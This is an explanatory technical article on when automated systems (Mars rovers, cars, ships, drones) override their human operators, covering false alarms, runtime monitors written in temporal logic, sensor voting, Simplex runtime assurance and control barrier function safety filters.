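# When an autonomous system should override its human operator, and how checks for violated requirements can trigger the override

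## What does it mean for a machine to override its operator?

An astronaut on Mars is driving a rover by remote control, misjudges a slope, and sends a command that would roll the rover over. The onboard software predicts the rollover and keeps the wheels still, so the rover stays upright and the astronaut temporarily loses control of it.

An automated system overrides its operator when it blocks, alters or replaces the operator's command without the operator's consent at that moment. The operator is whoever holds control beforehand, usually a person. In an override, the operator loses control authority, the power to decide which command reaches the machinery or the data. Overrides in airliners, cars, ship engines, medical devices and computer systems have much the same basic parts. Designers set a critical requirement, a condition that must hold throughout operation, such as a maximum tilt,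 a minimum oxygen level or uncorrupted records. A requirement monitor, which may be a program or a physical device, compares measurements with that requirement while the system runs. When the monitor reports a violation, another part of the system has to act on the controls.

### Adjustable autonomy

The rover is an example of adjustable autonomy, a design in which the division of control between human and machine can change while the system runs. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, set out the idea for NASA in 1998. Many machines, they observed, let the user choose between manual and automatic running but nothing in between. They wanted many levels, and they took "level of autonomy" to refer to any of four things:

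- how complex the commands are that the system executes;
- how many of its subsystems it controls by itself;
- under what circumstances it overrides manual control;
- how long it operates on its own.

A rover that can act on an order to look for layering in rocks has more autonomy by the first measure than one that can only drive straight for ten metres. A rover that can look after itself for a year has more autonomy by the fourth measure than one that can manage only a day. The four measures can vary separately. For example, a crew member may steer a rover metre by metre, which is low autonomy by most of these measures, while the software can still veto a few dangerous commands. Dorais and colleagues wanted the rover's software to have this kind of veto so that it could stop a driver from accidentally overturning the rover or draining its batteries until communication failed. They also wanted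 the crew to be able to switch off some or all of the automation for maintenance and repair.

*Safeguarded Teleoperation for Lunar Rovers* describes a working version of the veto for remote driving with a time delay. Users drive the rover on benign ground, and an onboard safeguarding system overwrites their commands in hazardous situations.

NASA's Curiosity rover, on Mars since 2012, also carries software that can stop a drive. A radio signal takes 8 to 21 minutes each way, so nobody on Earth can step in during a drive.

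*Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years* reports that the rover attempted 738 drives and that its fault protection software prevented or cut short 116 of them. Human planners set the software's thresholds for each drive after studying images of the ground ahead. When the software stops a drive, it therefore enforces the planners' threshold over their command to drive. The planners had predicted 29 of the 116 stops, 26 of them because the drive would run into a time limit.

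The operator can also be a program. On some drives, Curiosity's navigation software chooses each arc or turn, and the fault protection can halt that software just as it can halt a drive that people planned. Likewise, when one program checks the changes that another tries to make to a set of records, the program trying to make them is the operator.

### From a warning to a full takeover

Interventions can be ranked by how much authority they leave the operator. The mildest is to *warn* the operator, but the command still goes through unchanged, so a warning alone is not an override. The next is to *resist* the command. Honda's *Lane Change Collision Mitigation* does both. If a driver is about to change lanes while a vehicle approaches from behind in the next lane, the car gives audible and visible warnings and uses steering assistance to prompt the driver to give up the manoeuvre.

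A machine that *limits* a command carries out a weaker version of it. Marine Insight describes ship engines with an oil mist detector whose alarm slows the engine in "harbour mode", so that the ship can still manoeuvre, and shuts it down in "sea mode". A machine that *refuses* a command carries out none of it. After most faults, Curiosity rejects further drive commands, without trying to move, until the team on Earth clears the error. A machine can also *replace* the command with its own, as the lunar rover's safeguarding system does. In a *full takeover*, the machine sets aside all the operator's commands for a time. When Curiosity enters safe mode, it abandons the current plan and reboots its main computer. The mission lost three planned drives this way in seven years.

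A higher level of override takes more authority from the operator, but it is not always more dangerous. Stopping is usually safe for a rover, but it can be the worst thing for a ship to do in a narrow channel.

Designers must also decide whether the operator can resist an override. Under hard protection, the operator cannot cancel the override while it lasts, whereas soft protection lets the operator overcome it with deliberate extra effort. For example, the steering wheel may stiffen, but a driver who pulls harder can still turn it.

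Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？*, a Japanese essay on whether machines can prevent accidents from human error, shows why the choice between hard and soft protection depends on what the machine can detect. In one example, a petrol tanker just ahead brakes so suddenly that braking cannot prevent a crash, and the driver swerves towards the next lane, where another car is coming up from behind. Hard protection would lock the wheel and send the car into the tanker, while soft protection would let the driver force the wheel round and accept the lesser danger. The machine cannot determine whether the driver has overlooked the approaching car, judges it to be far enough away, or has seen it and is swerving anyway. Inagaki therefore prefers soft protection here, while accepting that the accident will happen if the driver has made a mistake.

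He defends hard protection for a different error, in which a driver in a car park means to brake but stamps on the accelerator. A device that recognises the car park and detects the hard press can cut the acceleration and apply the brakes, because the press almost certainly contradicts what the driver intends. A driver might have some rare reason to accelerate hard there, but the machine has far better grounds for inferring the driver's intention than it has in the lane change.

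### Failing to act and acting wrongly

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) begins with the ways people lose track of a situation. A driver may fail to notice something, misread it, or fail to foresee what comes next. Even a driver who understands everything correctly can run out of time. The paper then sorts control actions by whether the situation requires them, allows them or rules them out, and by whether the computer detects the driver performing them. Two of these combinations raise the question of an override.

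In the first case, the situation requires an action and the computer detects that the operator has not taken it. For example, the car ahead slows sharply and a distracted driver has not touched the brake. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Automatic braking overrides the driver even though there is no command to block, because the driver still has control and is letting the car continue.

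In the second case, the computer detects an action that the situation rules out. For example, the driver is about to change lanes without having noticed a faster vehicle approaching from behind in that lane. The computer can warn the driver, make the steering wheel harder to turn, or prevent the lane change.

For braking, the computer checks the traffic first and checks the driver only if it finds danger. Checking the driver is easy in this case because a modern car's electronics already detect when the brake pedal is pressed. For the lane change, the computer watches the driver first and must infer an intention, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, before it checks whether the lane is clear. Inagaki and Sheridan expect misreadings of the driver to be rare in the braking case but warn that they may not be negligible in the lane change. They also built a probability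 model to compare warnings with takeovers.

Drivers seem to feel the difference too. Inagaki and Sheridan describe driving-simulator experiments where people readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented accidents better than warnings that drivers disregarded. The simulated computer never made an error, so false alarms during the experiment can't explain their reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but object when it forbids what they want to do. They suggest soft protection as a compromise.

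### False positives and unjustified overrides

A false positive occurs when the monitor reports a violation that is not happening and is not going to happen. An unjustified override is a takeover that should not have happened, either because the monitor was wrong or because the operator would have done better.

On the cargo ship *Damgracht*, a false alarm triggered an automatic engine shutdown that led to a collision. The crew had replaced a failed cylinder head gasket, and the ship was heading into port, due to pass the outbound *AP Revelin* in a channel about 245 metres wide. Shortly before the ships met, the alarm panel recorded a high density of oil mist, which can explode inside an engine, according to The Nautical Institute's *False engine alarm causes collision* (2024). The main engine shut down, the ship also lost its bow thruster, and the two ships collided. The detector had reacted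 to water vapour, according to gCaptain's *False Alarm Led to Propulsion Loss and Collision Between Cargo Ships*. The US National Transportation Safety Board recorded no injuries and an estimated $3.4 million of damage to the *AP Revelin* (NTSB, 2023).

Some false positives go unnoticed. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if a car wrongly infers that its driver wants to change lanes and silently stiffens the steering wheel, the driver may never feel it because they don't intend to turn.

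Whether an alarm is false can also depend on how one states the requirement. When NASA's Spirit rover was stuck in sand in 2009, its first attempt to drive out lasted less than a second before the rover sensed too much sideways tilt and stopped. JPL's *Tilt Parameters End First Extrication Drive* (2009) explains that the team had allowed a change of less than one degree, knowing that such "hair triggers" might stop the rover often. The monitor correctly detected that the rover had crossed the limit, but crossing it did not mean that the rover was about to tip over. After a similar stop by Curiosity, Leonard David reported that a team member had explained the tilt limit as a software threshold for checking with Earth, not a physical limit. Such caution can also interfere with a rover's work. NASA's *Sols 2097-2099*, named for three Martian days, reports that Curiosity's safety software ended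 a drive early in a spot where the team could not safely use the robotic arm.

A takeover can be wrong even when the alarm that triggers it is correct. The operator may already be responding. For example, a driver may be braking for a slowing car ahead when the computer, which doesn't detect that the driver is braking, brakes as well. Inagaki and Sheridan think the result would be mild, with the car slowing a little more than the driver expected. The takeover can also be more dangerous than the hazard it responds to. In the tanker example, the monitor correctly reports a car approaching in the next lane, but locking the wheel exposes the driver to a more serious crash.

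Even when a monitor correctly detects a violated requirement, another requirement may matter more. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore. The pump that cooled its main engine stopped, the monitor correctly detected the drop in water pressure, and the engine shut itself down. The shutdown was meant to protect the engine and was in line with the ship-classification rules of the time, as The Maritime Executive's *Finding Loose Wire in Dali's Switchboard Took a Month* notes. But so close to a bridge, keeping propulsion mattered more than protecting the engine. The *Dali* struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge, and six highway workers died in the collapse.

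The automatic shutdown did not cause the first blackout, and a running engine might not have saved the bridge, because the blackout had also cut power to the steering pumps. Even so, NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) found that the shutdown arrangement "endangered the vessel" by reducing its ability to manoeuvre. The board recommended that the ship's manager identify the other vessels in its fleet with engines like the *Dali*'s and stop low cooling-water pressure from automatically shutting those engines down.

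## How can a system tell that a critical requirement is being violated?

The *Dali*'s engine shut down because a sensor registered low water pressure, and pressure is easy to compare with a limit. Many requirements can't be measured so directly. A crew must have breathable air, for example, but no sensor measures breathability. Before a computer can check such a requirement, engineers must choose a quantity to measure, a limit for it, how long a breach may last, and how much margin to leave before the limit.

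### From a sentence to a running check

NASA's limit on carbon dioxide in spacecraft shows why these choices matter. NASA's *6.0 Natural and Induced Environments* (2025) limits the gas's partial pressure, the part of the cabin's air pressure that it contributes, to a one-hour average of 3 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Averaging over an hour can hide short surges. If the level were 2.5 mmHg for 55 minutes and 8 mmHg for five, the average would be just under 3 and the cabin would meet the limit. Averaging over a shorter period would reveal the surge, but it would also make the system react to more harmless fluctuations.

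NASA once accepted carbon dioxide levels between 3.8 and 7.5 mmHg but lowered the limit after evidence from missions and research, partly to keep headaches rare, according to its *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023). *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight* (Evans, 2025) puts typical levels on the International Space Station at 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg, so a controller that overrode the crew whenever the level passed 3 mmHg could do so very often. NASA's standard leaves the limit for abnormal conditions to each programme, because the right number depends on factors such as how long the exposure lasts and whether the crew can get medical care. The limit that justifies an override can therefore differ from the one that defines good air.

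The standard requires an alert when carbon dioxide or oxygen levels are outside safe limits, but for trace chemicals and lunar dust it requires one earlier, as levels approach the limit.

Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, in *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors*, followed one requirement all the way from English to running code. If an aircraft's airspeed falls below 100 metres per second in flight, the autopilot must bring it back to at least 100 within ten seconds. The steps are as follows:

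1. An engineer rewrites the sentence in a restricted form of English, using a NASA program called FRET. The form has slots for scope, condition, component, timing and response, as *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) explains. Here the scope is flight, the condition is an airspeed below 100, and the timing is "within 10 seconds".
2. FRET translates the result into a logical formula. It also draws a diagram, which helps the engineer check that the formula has the intended meaning.
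3. The engineer ties each term to data. "Flight", for example, becomes an altitude above zero.
4. Two more programs, Ogma and Copilot, turn the formula into code that runs in a predictable amount of time and memory.
5. A programmer writes the response to a violation.

Mistakes can enter at any step. For instance, if "altitude" means height above sea level, an aircraft parked at a mountain airport counts as flying.

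Perez and colleagues tested their monitor in a flight simulator by deliberately stalling an aircraft. The monitor reported a violation only after the airspeed had been too low for ten seconds, because the formula gives the autopilot that long to correct the speed. It kept reporting a violation after the aircraft had recovered, because the formula also requires the rule to have held at every moment so far. A single breach therefore makes the formula false for the rest of the flight. That is useful for an accident record, but an override needs an earlier trigger and a way to tell when the danger is over.

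Limits may also change from one flight to the next. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020), which describes a NASA project on monitoring flight software, suggests building common monitors in advance and filling in the limits before take-off.

Many developers check something simpler than a full requirement. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports a 2019 survey in which 34 people answered a question about monitoring autonomous software while it ran. The most common method was checking values and their ranges, at 29%, while 21% monitored requirements. Only 3% said their system responded to violations by taking control from the operator.

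### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Runtime verification means checking a system against a precise requirement while it runs. It covers only the run in progress, whereas a proof made beforehand can cover every possible run. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, argue that such proofs are impractical, or even impossible, for many complex autonomous systems. Their software generates monitors from requirements written in signal temporal logic, a notation for measurements that change over time.

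Suppose that carbon dioxide must not stay above 4.0 units for more than five minutes at a stretch. If *c* is the measured level, the requirement becomes:

**G F[0,5] (c ≤ 4.0)**

G ("globally") means "at every moment", and F ("finally") means "at some moment in this window", which here is the next five minutes. So, starting from any moment, the level must be at or below 4.0 at some point within the next five minutes. Yamaguchi and colleagues use the same G F pattern for a household robot so that small, brief errors in its perception do not count as violations.

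A formula like this can give a yes or no, but it can also give a number called robustness, the signed distance to violation. A positive number means that the measurements satisfy the requirement, and a negative number means that they violate it. The monitor calculates robustness from the inside of the formula outwards:

- For c ≤ 4.0, robustness is 4.0 − c.
- For two conditions joined by "and", it is the smaller of their two values. For "or", it is the larger.
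- For G, it is the lowest value in the window, because one bad moment is enough to break the requirement.
- For F, it is the highest value in the window, because one good moment is enough to meet it.

Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate this with two runs of a controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. In one run the output peaked 0.048 below the limit, so robustness was +0.048. In the other it peaked 0.198 above the limit, so robustness was −0.198. Conventions differ on how to interpret a robustness of exactly zero. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats it as inconclusive, while *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) counts it as satisfying the requirement.

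The carbon dioxide formula refers to the future, so a monitor cannot evaluate it immediately. At noon, nobody can know whether the level will drop by 12:05. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore wait until the five-minute window closes and rewrite the formula in terms of the past. The monitor then checks whether the level has been at or below 4.0 at some moment in the last five minutes, which requires only recorded data.

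The table shows how this would work with invented readings, one a minute, starting at minute 0.

| Minute | Reading | 4.0 − reading | Highest value in the last five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 4.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 4.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 4.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The last column stays at +0.2 through five bad readings and then turns negative at minute 6, when the good reading drops out of the window. The result is correct, but the number doesn't reflect how little time is left. Researchers have also defined time robustness, which measures how far the signal would have to shift in time to change the verdict.

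A positive robustness value can also be misleading. Yamaguchi and colleagues give the example of a system that must answer every request within five time steps. If no request ever arrives, the system satisfies the requirement with positive robustness, even though its ability to answer was never tested. They therefore offer a variant that separates a system's inputs from its outputs, which shows when a requirement holds only because the situation it covers never occurred.

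Requirements can also concern the order of events. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes monitors for software agents built on large language models. One rule forbids an agent from deleting the last copy of any data unless someone has released it for deletion within a set period beforehand. A monitor for this rule needs a reliable log of deletions and releases, but no physical sensor.

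### Predicting a violation

An override that starts when the limit is crossed may start too late. Suppose that carbon dioxide stands at 3.1 units, the limit is 4.0, and the level is rising by 0.03 a minute. If the rise continues at the same rate:

time to violation = (4.0 − 3.1) ÷ 0.03 = 30 minutes

If the remedy takes 12 minutes to stop the rise, it must start within 30 − 12 = 18 minutes, by which time the level will have reached 3.64. The margin needed below the limit is therefore the rate of rise multiplied by the time the remedy takes, so a faster rise requires a larger margin.

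Small errors in the estimated rate or the sensor reading can greatly shorten the time left to act. If the true rise is 0.045 a minute, the violation is 20 minutes away and only 8 minutes remain to start the remedy. If the sensor also reads 0.3 units too low, just over one minute remains.

The prediction can also be too pessimistic. According to NASA's figures, a crew member exercising hard gives off about seven times as much carbon dioxide as during ordinary activity. A monitor that extended a straight line from readings taken during a half-hour workout might predict a violation that never happens.

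Aircraft monitors make similar forecasts. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, describe one that checks whether a drone is keeping far enough from another aircraft. If **s** is the other aircraft's horizontal position relative to the drone and **v** is its relative velocity, the time until they are closest is:

t = −(**s** · **v**) ÷ (**v** · **v**)

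If the other aircraft is 6,000 metres ahead and 800 metres to one side, and the two are closing at 100 metres per second along the line of flight, they will be closest in 60 seconds, at 800 metres apart. The monitor reports a horizontal violation if they are already too close or will pass too close within a set time. With limits of 1,000 metres and 40 seconds, it would report the violation 20 seconds from now. It raises the alarm only if a similar check on altitude also finds a violation. The calculation assumes that neither aircraft turns or changes speed.

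A model of the system can predict violations better than straight-line extrapolation. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) describes a monitor that considers only futures that a trusted model allows. If all of them break the requirement, the monitor can report the violation before it happens. It also checks each observed event against the model and reports a mismatch separately from a broken requirement. The separate report matters for an override because once the system has departed from the model, the model's forecasts are no longer a sound reason to take control.

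A single forecast is not enough when the future depends partly on chance. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) therefore allows the system's path to be one outcome of a random process.

Sometimes the monitor can act on a planned change instead of a trend. Scott and colleagues worked with a team at NASA's Langley Research Center on monitors that flew on drones. These warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

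### Can the data be trusted?

A faulty sensor can make a safe system look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe, and overrides based on faulty readings have led to fatal crashes. The simplest defence is a range check, which rejects impossible values such as a negative amount of carbon dioxide. A rate check rejects changes too fast to be real, but its limits need to be set carefully because a fire or leak can cause real readings to change suddenly. Neither check catches a sensor stuck at a normal value, so designers may add a check for readings that never vary.

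Averaging reduces random noise but delays detection. Scott and colleagues describe a simple thermostat program that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on if the result is below 18°C. If a room at 20°C suddenly cooled to 15°C, the average would fall below 18°C only after three cold readings. A single wildly wrong value can also distort the average. The thermostat's probe can report temperatures down to −50°C, and one such reading among four of 20°C would lower the average to 6°C. A range check suited to a room would remove that reading before averaging.

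How often the monitor samples the system also matters. According to NASA, Copilot samples the system's values instead of adding checks throughout the system's code. Copilot will therefore miss a fault that appears and disappears between two samples.

A second sensor can show whether an alarming reading is correct. In *Adjustably Autonomous Multi-agent Plan Execution with an Internal Spacecraft Free-Flying Robot Prototype*, Dorais and Nicewarner describe a test scenario in which a fixed sensor on the space station reports a high temperature near a storage locker. The life-support software cannot determine whether equipment is overheating or the sensor is broken, and its designers have programmed it to treat the two as equally likely, so it sends a small flying robot to measure the temperature at the same place.

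If the two readings disagree, the software diagnoses a failure of the fixed sensor and prompts a crew member to repair it. The robot then measures again to confirm the repair. If the readings agree, the software diagnoses an overheating locker nearby. The robot turns to scan the area with a thermal camera and flies towards the strongest source of heat, a locker in the neighbouring rack. The software switches off the equipment inside, and the robot checks that the temperature has fallen.

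This reasoning is called model-based diagnosis. The software has a model of how each part behaves when it works and when it fails, and it searches for the combination of working and failed parts that best explains the readings. When two explanations fit equally well, it can look for a measurement that would distinguish them. Here, the answer depends on the robot's own thermometer being right, because two sensors that disagree cannot by themselves show which one is wrong. The robot's trip also takes time, so this check may be fast enough for a warm locker but is too slow for a rover about to tip over.

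Writing separate requirements for each component can also help locate a fault. Yamaguchi and colleagues wrote requirements for a simulated household robot's perception, route planning and movement, plus an overall requirement to avoid collisions. When they deliberately broke the route planner, the robot hit a desk. The planner's robustness fell below zero before the collision requirement failed, while perception and movement stayed within their limits. Yamaguchi and colleagues caution that a component can violate its requirement without causing the whole system to fail.

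Cameras present a harder problem because the "reading" is a judgement by a machine-learning model. In *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021) consider a search drone that reports a possible victim with a confidence score of 0.43. The score may be unreliable if the scene differs from the model's training images, for example because it is snowing. The model can even be wrong with high confidence. The researchers therefore proposed separately estimating whether the model is reliable in the current conditions, though they had not yet built the full system. Their design includes a hysteresis band, a gap between the level that raises an alert and the level that clears it, so that small fluctuations do not switch the alert on and off.

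Some requirements have no adequate sensor. Dorais and colleagues noted in 1998 that the built-in sensors available for some life-support systems were not sensitive or reliable enough, so they expected the crew to take samples by hand. A monitor cannot check such a requirement continuously.

### Voting between sensors

When a decision cannot wait for a flying robot, designers can install several sensors from the start and let them vote. Suppose that a system has three separate channels, each with its own sensor and monitor, and that each has a 0.01 probability of giving a false positive, or "false trip", in a given month. Suppose also that the channels fail independently and that the system acts only if at least two of them report a violation. The probability of a false trip is then:

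- exactly two channels wrong: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297
- all three wrong: 0.01³ = 0.000001
- total: 0.000298, or about 0.0003

That is more than thirty times better than a single channel. The same arithmetic applies to missed violations. The table assumes each channel also has a 0.01 probability of missing a violation.

| Arrangement | False trip | Missed violation |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
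| One out of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two out of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

With one-out-of-two voting, either channel can trigger the override. The system misses a violation only if both channels miss it, but it has nearly twice as many false trips as a single channel. Two-out-of-two voting requires both channels to agree, so it has fewer false trips but misses more violations. It suits cases in which a false trip is the greater danger, such as a ship's engine shutting down in a narrow waterway. Two-out-of-three voting has fewer false trips and misses fewer violations than a single channel, but it needs a third sensor. Designers must also choose which two-channel arrangement the system uses while one of the three sensors is out of service.

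These figures depend on the channels failing independently, and they often do not. Suppose one tenth of each channel's false trips come from a cause that affects all three at once. The probability of a false trip from that shared cause is then 0.001. With the remaining independent failures, the total is about 0.0012, four times the earlier result. Adding more identical channels would not bring the total below 0.001, because voting cannot remove a fault that affects every channel.

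An ordinary cause can make several sensors wrong at once. On the *Damgracht*, an oil mist detector reacted to water vapour. Three detectors of the same type in the same place might all have done so, and voting would have confirmed the false alarm. Sensors can also all miss the same hazard. NASA warns that fixed sensors do not measure local fluctuations in carbon dioxide. Three sensors beside a fan could all give normal readings while an astronaut elsewhere breathes a pocket of high carbon dioxide. Using different types of sensor in different places reduces these risks.

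The monitor's software can also be a shared cause of failure, because if three channels run the same faulty code, all three could make the same mistake. Scott and colleagues built a tool that checks whether the code Copilot generates behaves exactly as the monitor's definition requires. The tool found several bugs in Copilot, including one that made the generated code return 1 instead of 0 for the sign of zero. Copilot's developers have since fixed them.

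### What no monitor can catch

Scott and colleagues distinguish between verifying a monitor, which shows that its code matches the written requirement, and validating it, which shows that the requirement expresses what people actually need. A fully verified monitor can still check for the wrong thing if the written requirement doesn't match that need.

A check can also leave out something important. Even a perfect carbon dioxide monitor won't detect smoke or a toxic chemical. NASA's standard has separate requirements for these, and it calls for broad monitoring of trace contaminants partly because some toxic substances "cannot be predicted now". Even broad monitoring can detect a substance only if the instruments respond to it.

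Testing can expose some bad requirements in advance. Perez and colleagues attached monitors to two sets of industrial control software and fed the software random data. They found inputs that violated some of the requirements, and did so within seconds in cases where more exhaustive methods had run out of time. Such an input shows that the software and the requirement conflict, but engineers still have to decide which is wrong. Tests in simulation can also miss bad requirements. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a robotic system for grasping space debris whose monitors detected faults researchers had deliberately introduced. The same experiments showed that some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation did not fit the limits of the physical hardware.

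A requirement can be right almost all the time and still have exceptions. Many drones fly home when their battery runs low, which normally prevents a crash. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, describe an exception that came up in discussions with the US Navy. If a drone that can float has found someone overboard, and no other drone or rescuer is nearby, flying home would mean abandoning that person. The drone should stay, land on the water when its battery runs out, and act as a beacon. As on the *Dali*, a correct reading would trigger the wrong action. Agrawal and colleagues would have the software suspend the rule automatically here, but let the operator switch it back on, since the operator might have reasons to bring the drone home anyway.

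## How does a detected violation turn into a takeover?

Once a monitor reports a violation, the system has to take over while it can still prevent harm. Runtime assurance is the general practice of checking an operator's commands while the system runs and changing the unsafe ones. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture.

### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has four parts. The primary controller does the ordinary work and is in control most of the time. A monitor watches the system's state and the primary controller's commands. A backup controller, much simpler than the primary, can keep the system safe but may not be able to do much else. A switch selects which controller's commands reach the machinery.

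According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the Simplex architecture as a way to test new, complex controllers on dangerous equipment and update control software while it was running. If the new controller misbehaved, the old, trusted one could take over. The primary controller can also be a person, such as a pilot (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

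In its simplest form, the system repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to a moment later.
3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from that state, the switch lets the command through.
4. If not, the switch sends the backup's command instead.

None of these steps depends on how the primary controller chose its command. Engineers can therefore establish that the system is safe by verifying the monitor, the switch and usually the backup, without proving anything about the primary. This is useful when the primary is a pilot or a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues add that the proof gets no harder as the primary becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the primary changes. There is no universal rule for when to switch, so engineers have to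 design one for each use.

Override systems also need a rule for returning control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), control returns to the primary controller once the system is safe and stable. If control returned as soon as the alarm cleared, an operator still giving the same bad command would immediately trigger it again, and control could switch back and forth. Many systems therefore "latch", meaning that the backup stays in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the system reaching a particular state, or a person resetting it.

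### Which states are recoverable?

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet violated the requirement to avoid a collision, but no brakes could stop it in time. A switch that waited for the violation, or even until the car was two feet from the wall, would act too late to prevent the crash.

Designers therefore distinguish allowed states, which meet the requirement now, from recoverable states, from which the backup can go on meeting it. *Certified Control* (2021) calls the second group the recovery region. If *A* is the set of allowed states, the set of recoverable states is:

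**R = { x : x_b(t) is in A for every t ≥ 0 }**

Here *x* is the system's present state, such as a car's position and speed, and *x_b(t)* is the state it would reach after *t* seconds if the backup took over now. The switch has to act while the system is still inside *R*. The size of *R* depends on the backup. For example, a backup that can steer a car as well as brake can escape from some states in which braking alone would fail.

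One way to check whether a state is in *R* is to calculate the region's boundary in advance, so the computer only has to compare the current state with a formula. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that these checks take little computing time but are overcautious when the formula covers only part of the recoverable region. For complicated machines, the boundary may be too difficult to calculate.

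The alternative is to simulate the backup while the system runs. A computer cannot simulate an endless future, so it checks that the backup would bring the system to a state where it can safely remain. A car could stand still in a safe place, an aeroplane could circle at a safe height, and a spacecraft could settle into a safe orbit.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checking plans by simulation at run time can replace a proof that the backup is safe. A command goes through only if the system also has a checked plan for getting to safety afterwards. If the backup later fails to produce a new plan, the system follows the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

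### Why a warning has to come earlier than a takeover

Suppose that a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can reduce its speed by 8 metres per second every second, and its automatic system needs 0.2 seconds to apply them. A driver needs 1.5 seconds to react to a warning. The distance needed to stop is:

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

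| | Distance before braking starts | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine brakes | 20 × 0.2 = 4 m | 20² ÷ 16 = 25 m | 29 m |
| Driver brakes after a warning | 20 × 1.5 = 30 m | 20² ÷ 16 = 25 m | 55 m |

If the car only warned its driver 29 metres from the obstacle, it would hit the obstacle at full speed, because it would cover 30 metres in the time the driver takes to react.

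A useful warning has to come by 55 metres, which is 1.3 seconds before the machine would need to brake. The evidence of a coming crash is weaker at that distance, because an attentive driver may be about to brake or steer around the obstacle, and a pedestrian may step out of the way. By 29 metres, fewer harmless explanations remain, and a driver who has only just noticed the danger can no longer stop in time. For the same hazard, a warning system will therefore tend to raise more false alarms than a system that takes over at the last moment, although a mistaken warning usually does less harm than mistaken braking.

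A car can use both. It can sound a warning at 55 metres and brake at 29 metres if the driver has not responded.

### Safety filters

A Simplex switch replaces the operator's whole command, while a safety filter changes it only as much as safety requires. For example, if a driver presses the accelerator too hard, the filter might reduce the acceleration instead of braking hard.

The usual mathematical tool is a control barrier function, written *h(x)*. It measures how much room the system has left: it is positive inside a set of recoverable states and zero at the edge. The filter allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

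**∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))**

The symbols are:

- *x*, the state of the system, and *u*, the command sent to it;
- *f(x)*, the rate at which the state would change if the command were zero;
- *g(x)*, which gives the effect of the command on that rate;
- *∇h(x)*, the gradient of *h*, which shows how the remaining room changes as each part of the state changes;
- *α*, a function that always increases and equals zero when *h* is zero.

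The left-hand side is the rate at which the remaining room grows or shrinks. The condition lets the room shrink, but ever more slowly as it runs out. At the edge, where *h* is zero, the room can't shrink at all, so the system never crosses the edge.

Many commands may satisfy the condition. The filter selects the one closest to what the operator wanted:

**choose u to minimise ‖u − u_op‖², subject to the condition above and to u being in U**

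Here *u_op* is the operator's command, *U* is the set of commands that the machinery can carry out, and ‖u − u_op‖ is the size of the difference between *u* and *u_op*. If the operator's command is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. For *h* to qualify as a control barrier function, there must always be at least one command in *U* that satisfies the condition.

In the braking example, with the 0.2-second delay left out for simplicity, let *d* be the distance to the obstacle and *v* the speed. The remaining room is the distance minus the braking distance:

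h = d − v² ÷ 16

If *u* is the car's acceleration, with negative values for braking, and α(h) is 0.5*h*, the condition becomes:

u ≤ 8 × (0.5h ÷ v − 1)

The table shows how the filter would respond when a driver travelling at 20 metres per second asks for an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared (m/s²).

| Distance to obstacle | Remaining room, *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | Command sent to the car |
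|---|---|---|---|
| 105 m | 80 m | +8 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 65 m | 40 m | 0 | 0 |
| 45 m | 20 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² | −8 m/s² |

Each row assumes that the car is still doing 20 metres per second, though in practice the filter would already have slowed it. A driver who braked at 5 m/s² from 45 metres would feel no intervention, because that command already satisfies the limit.

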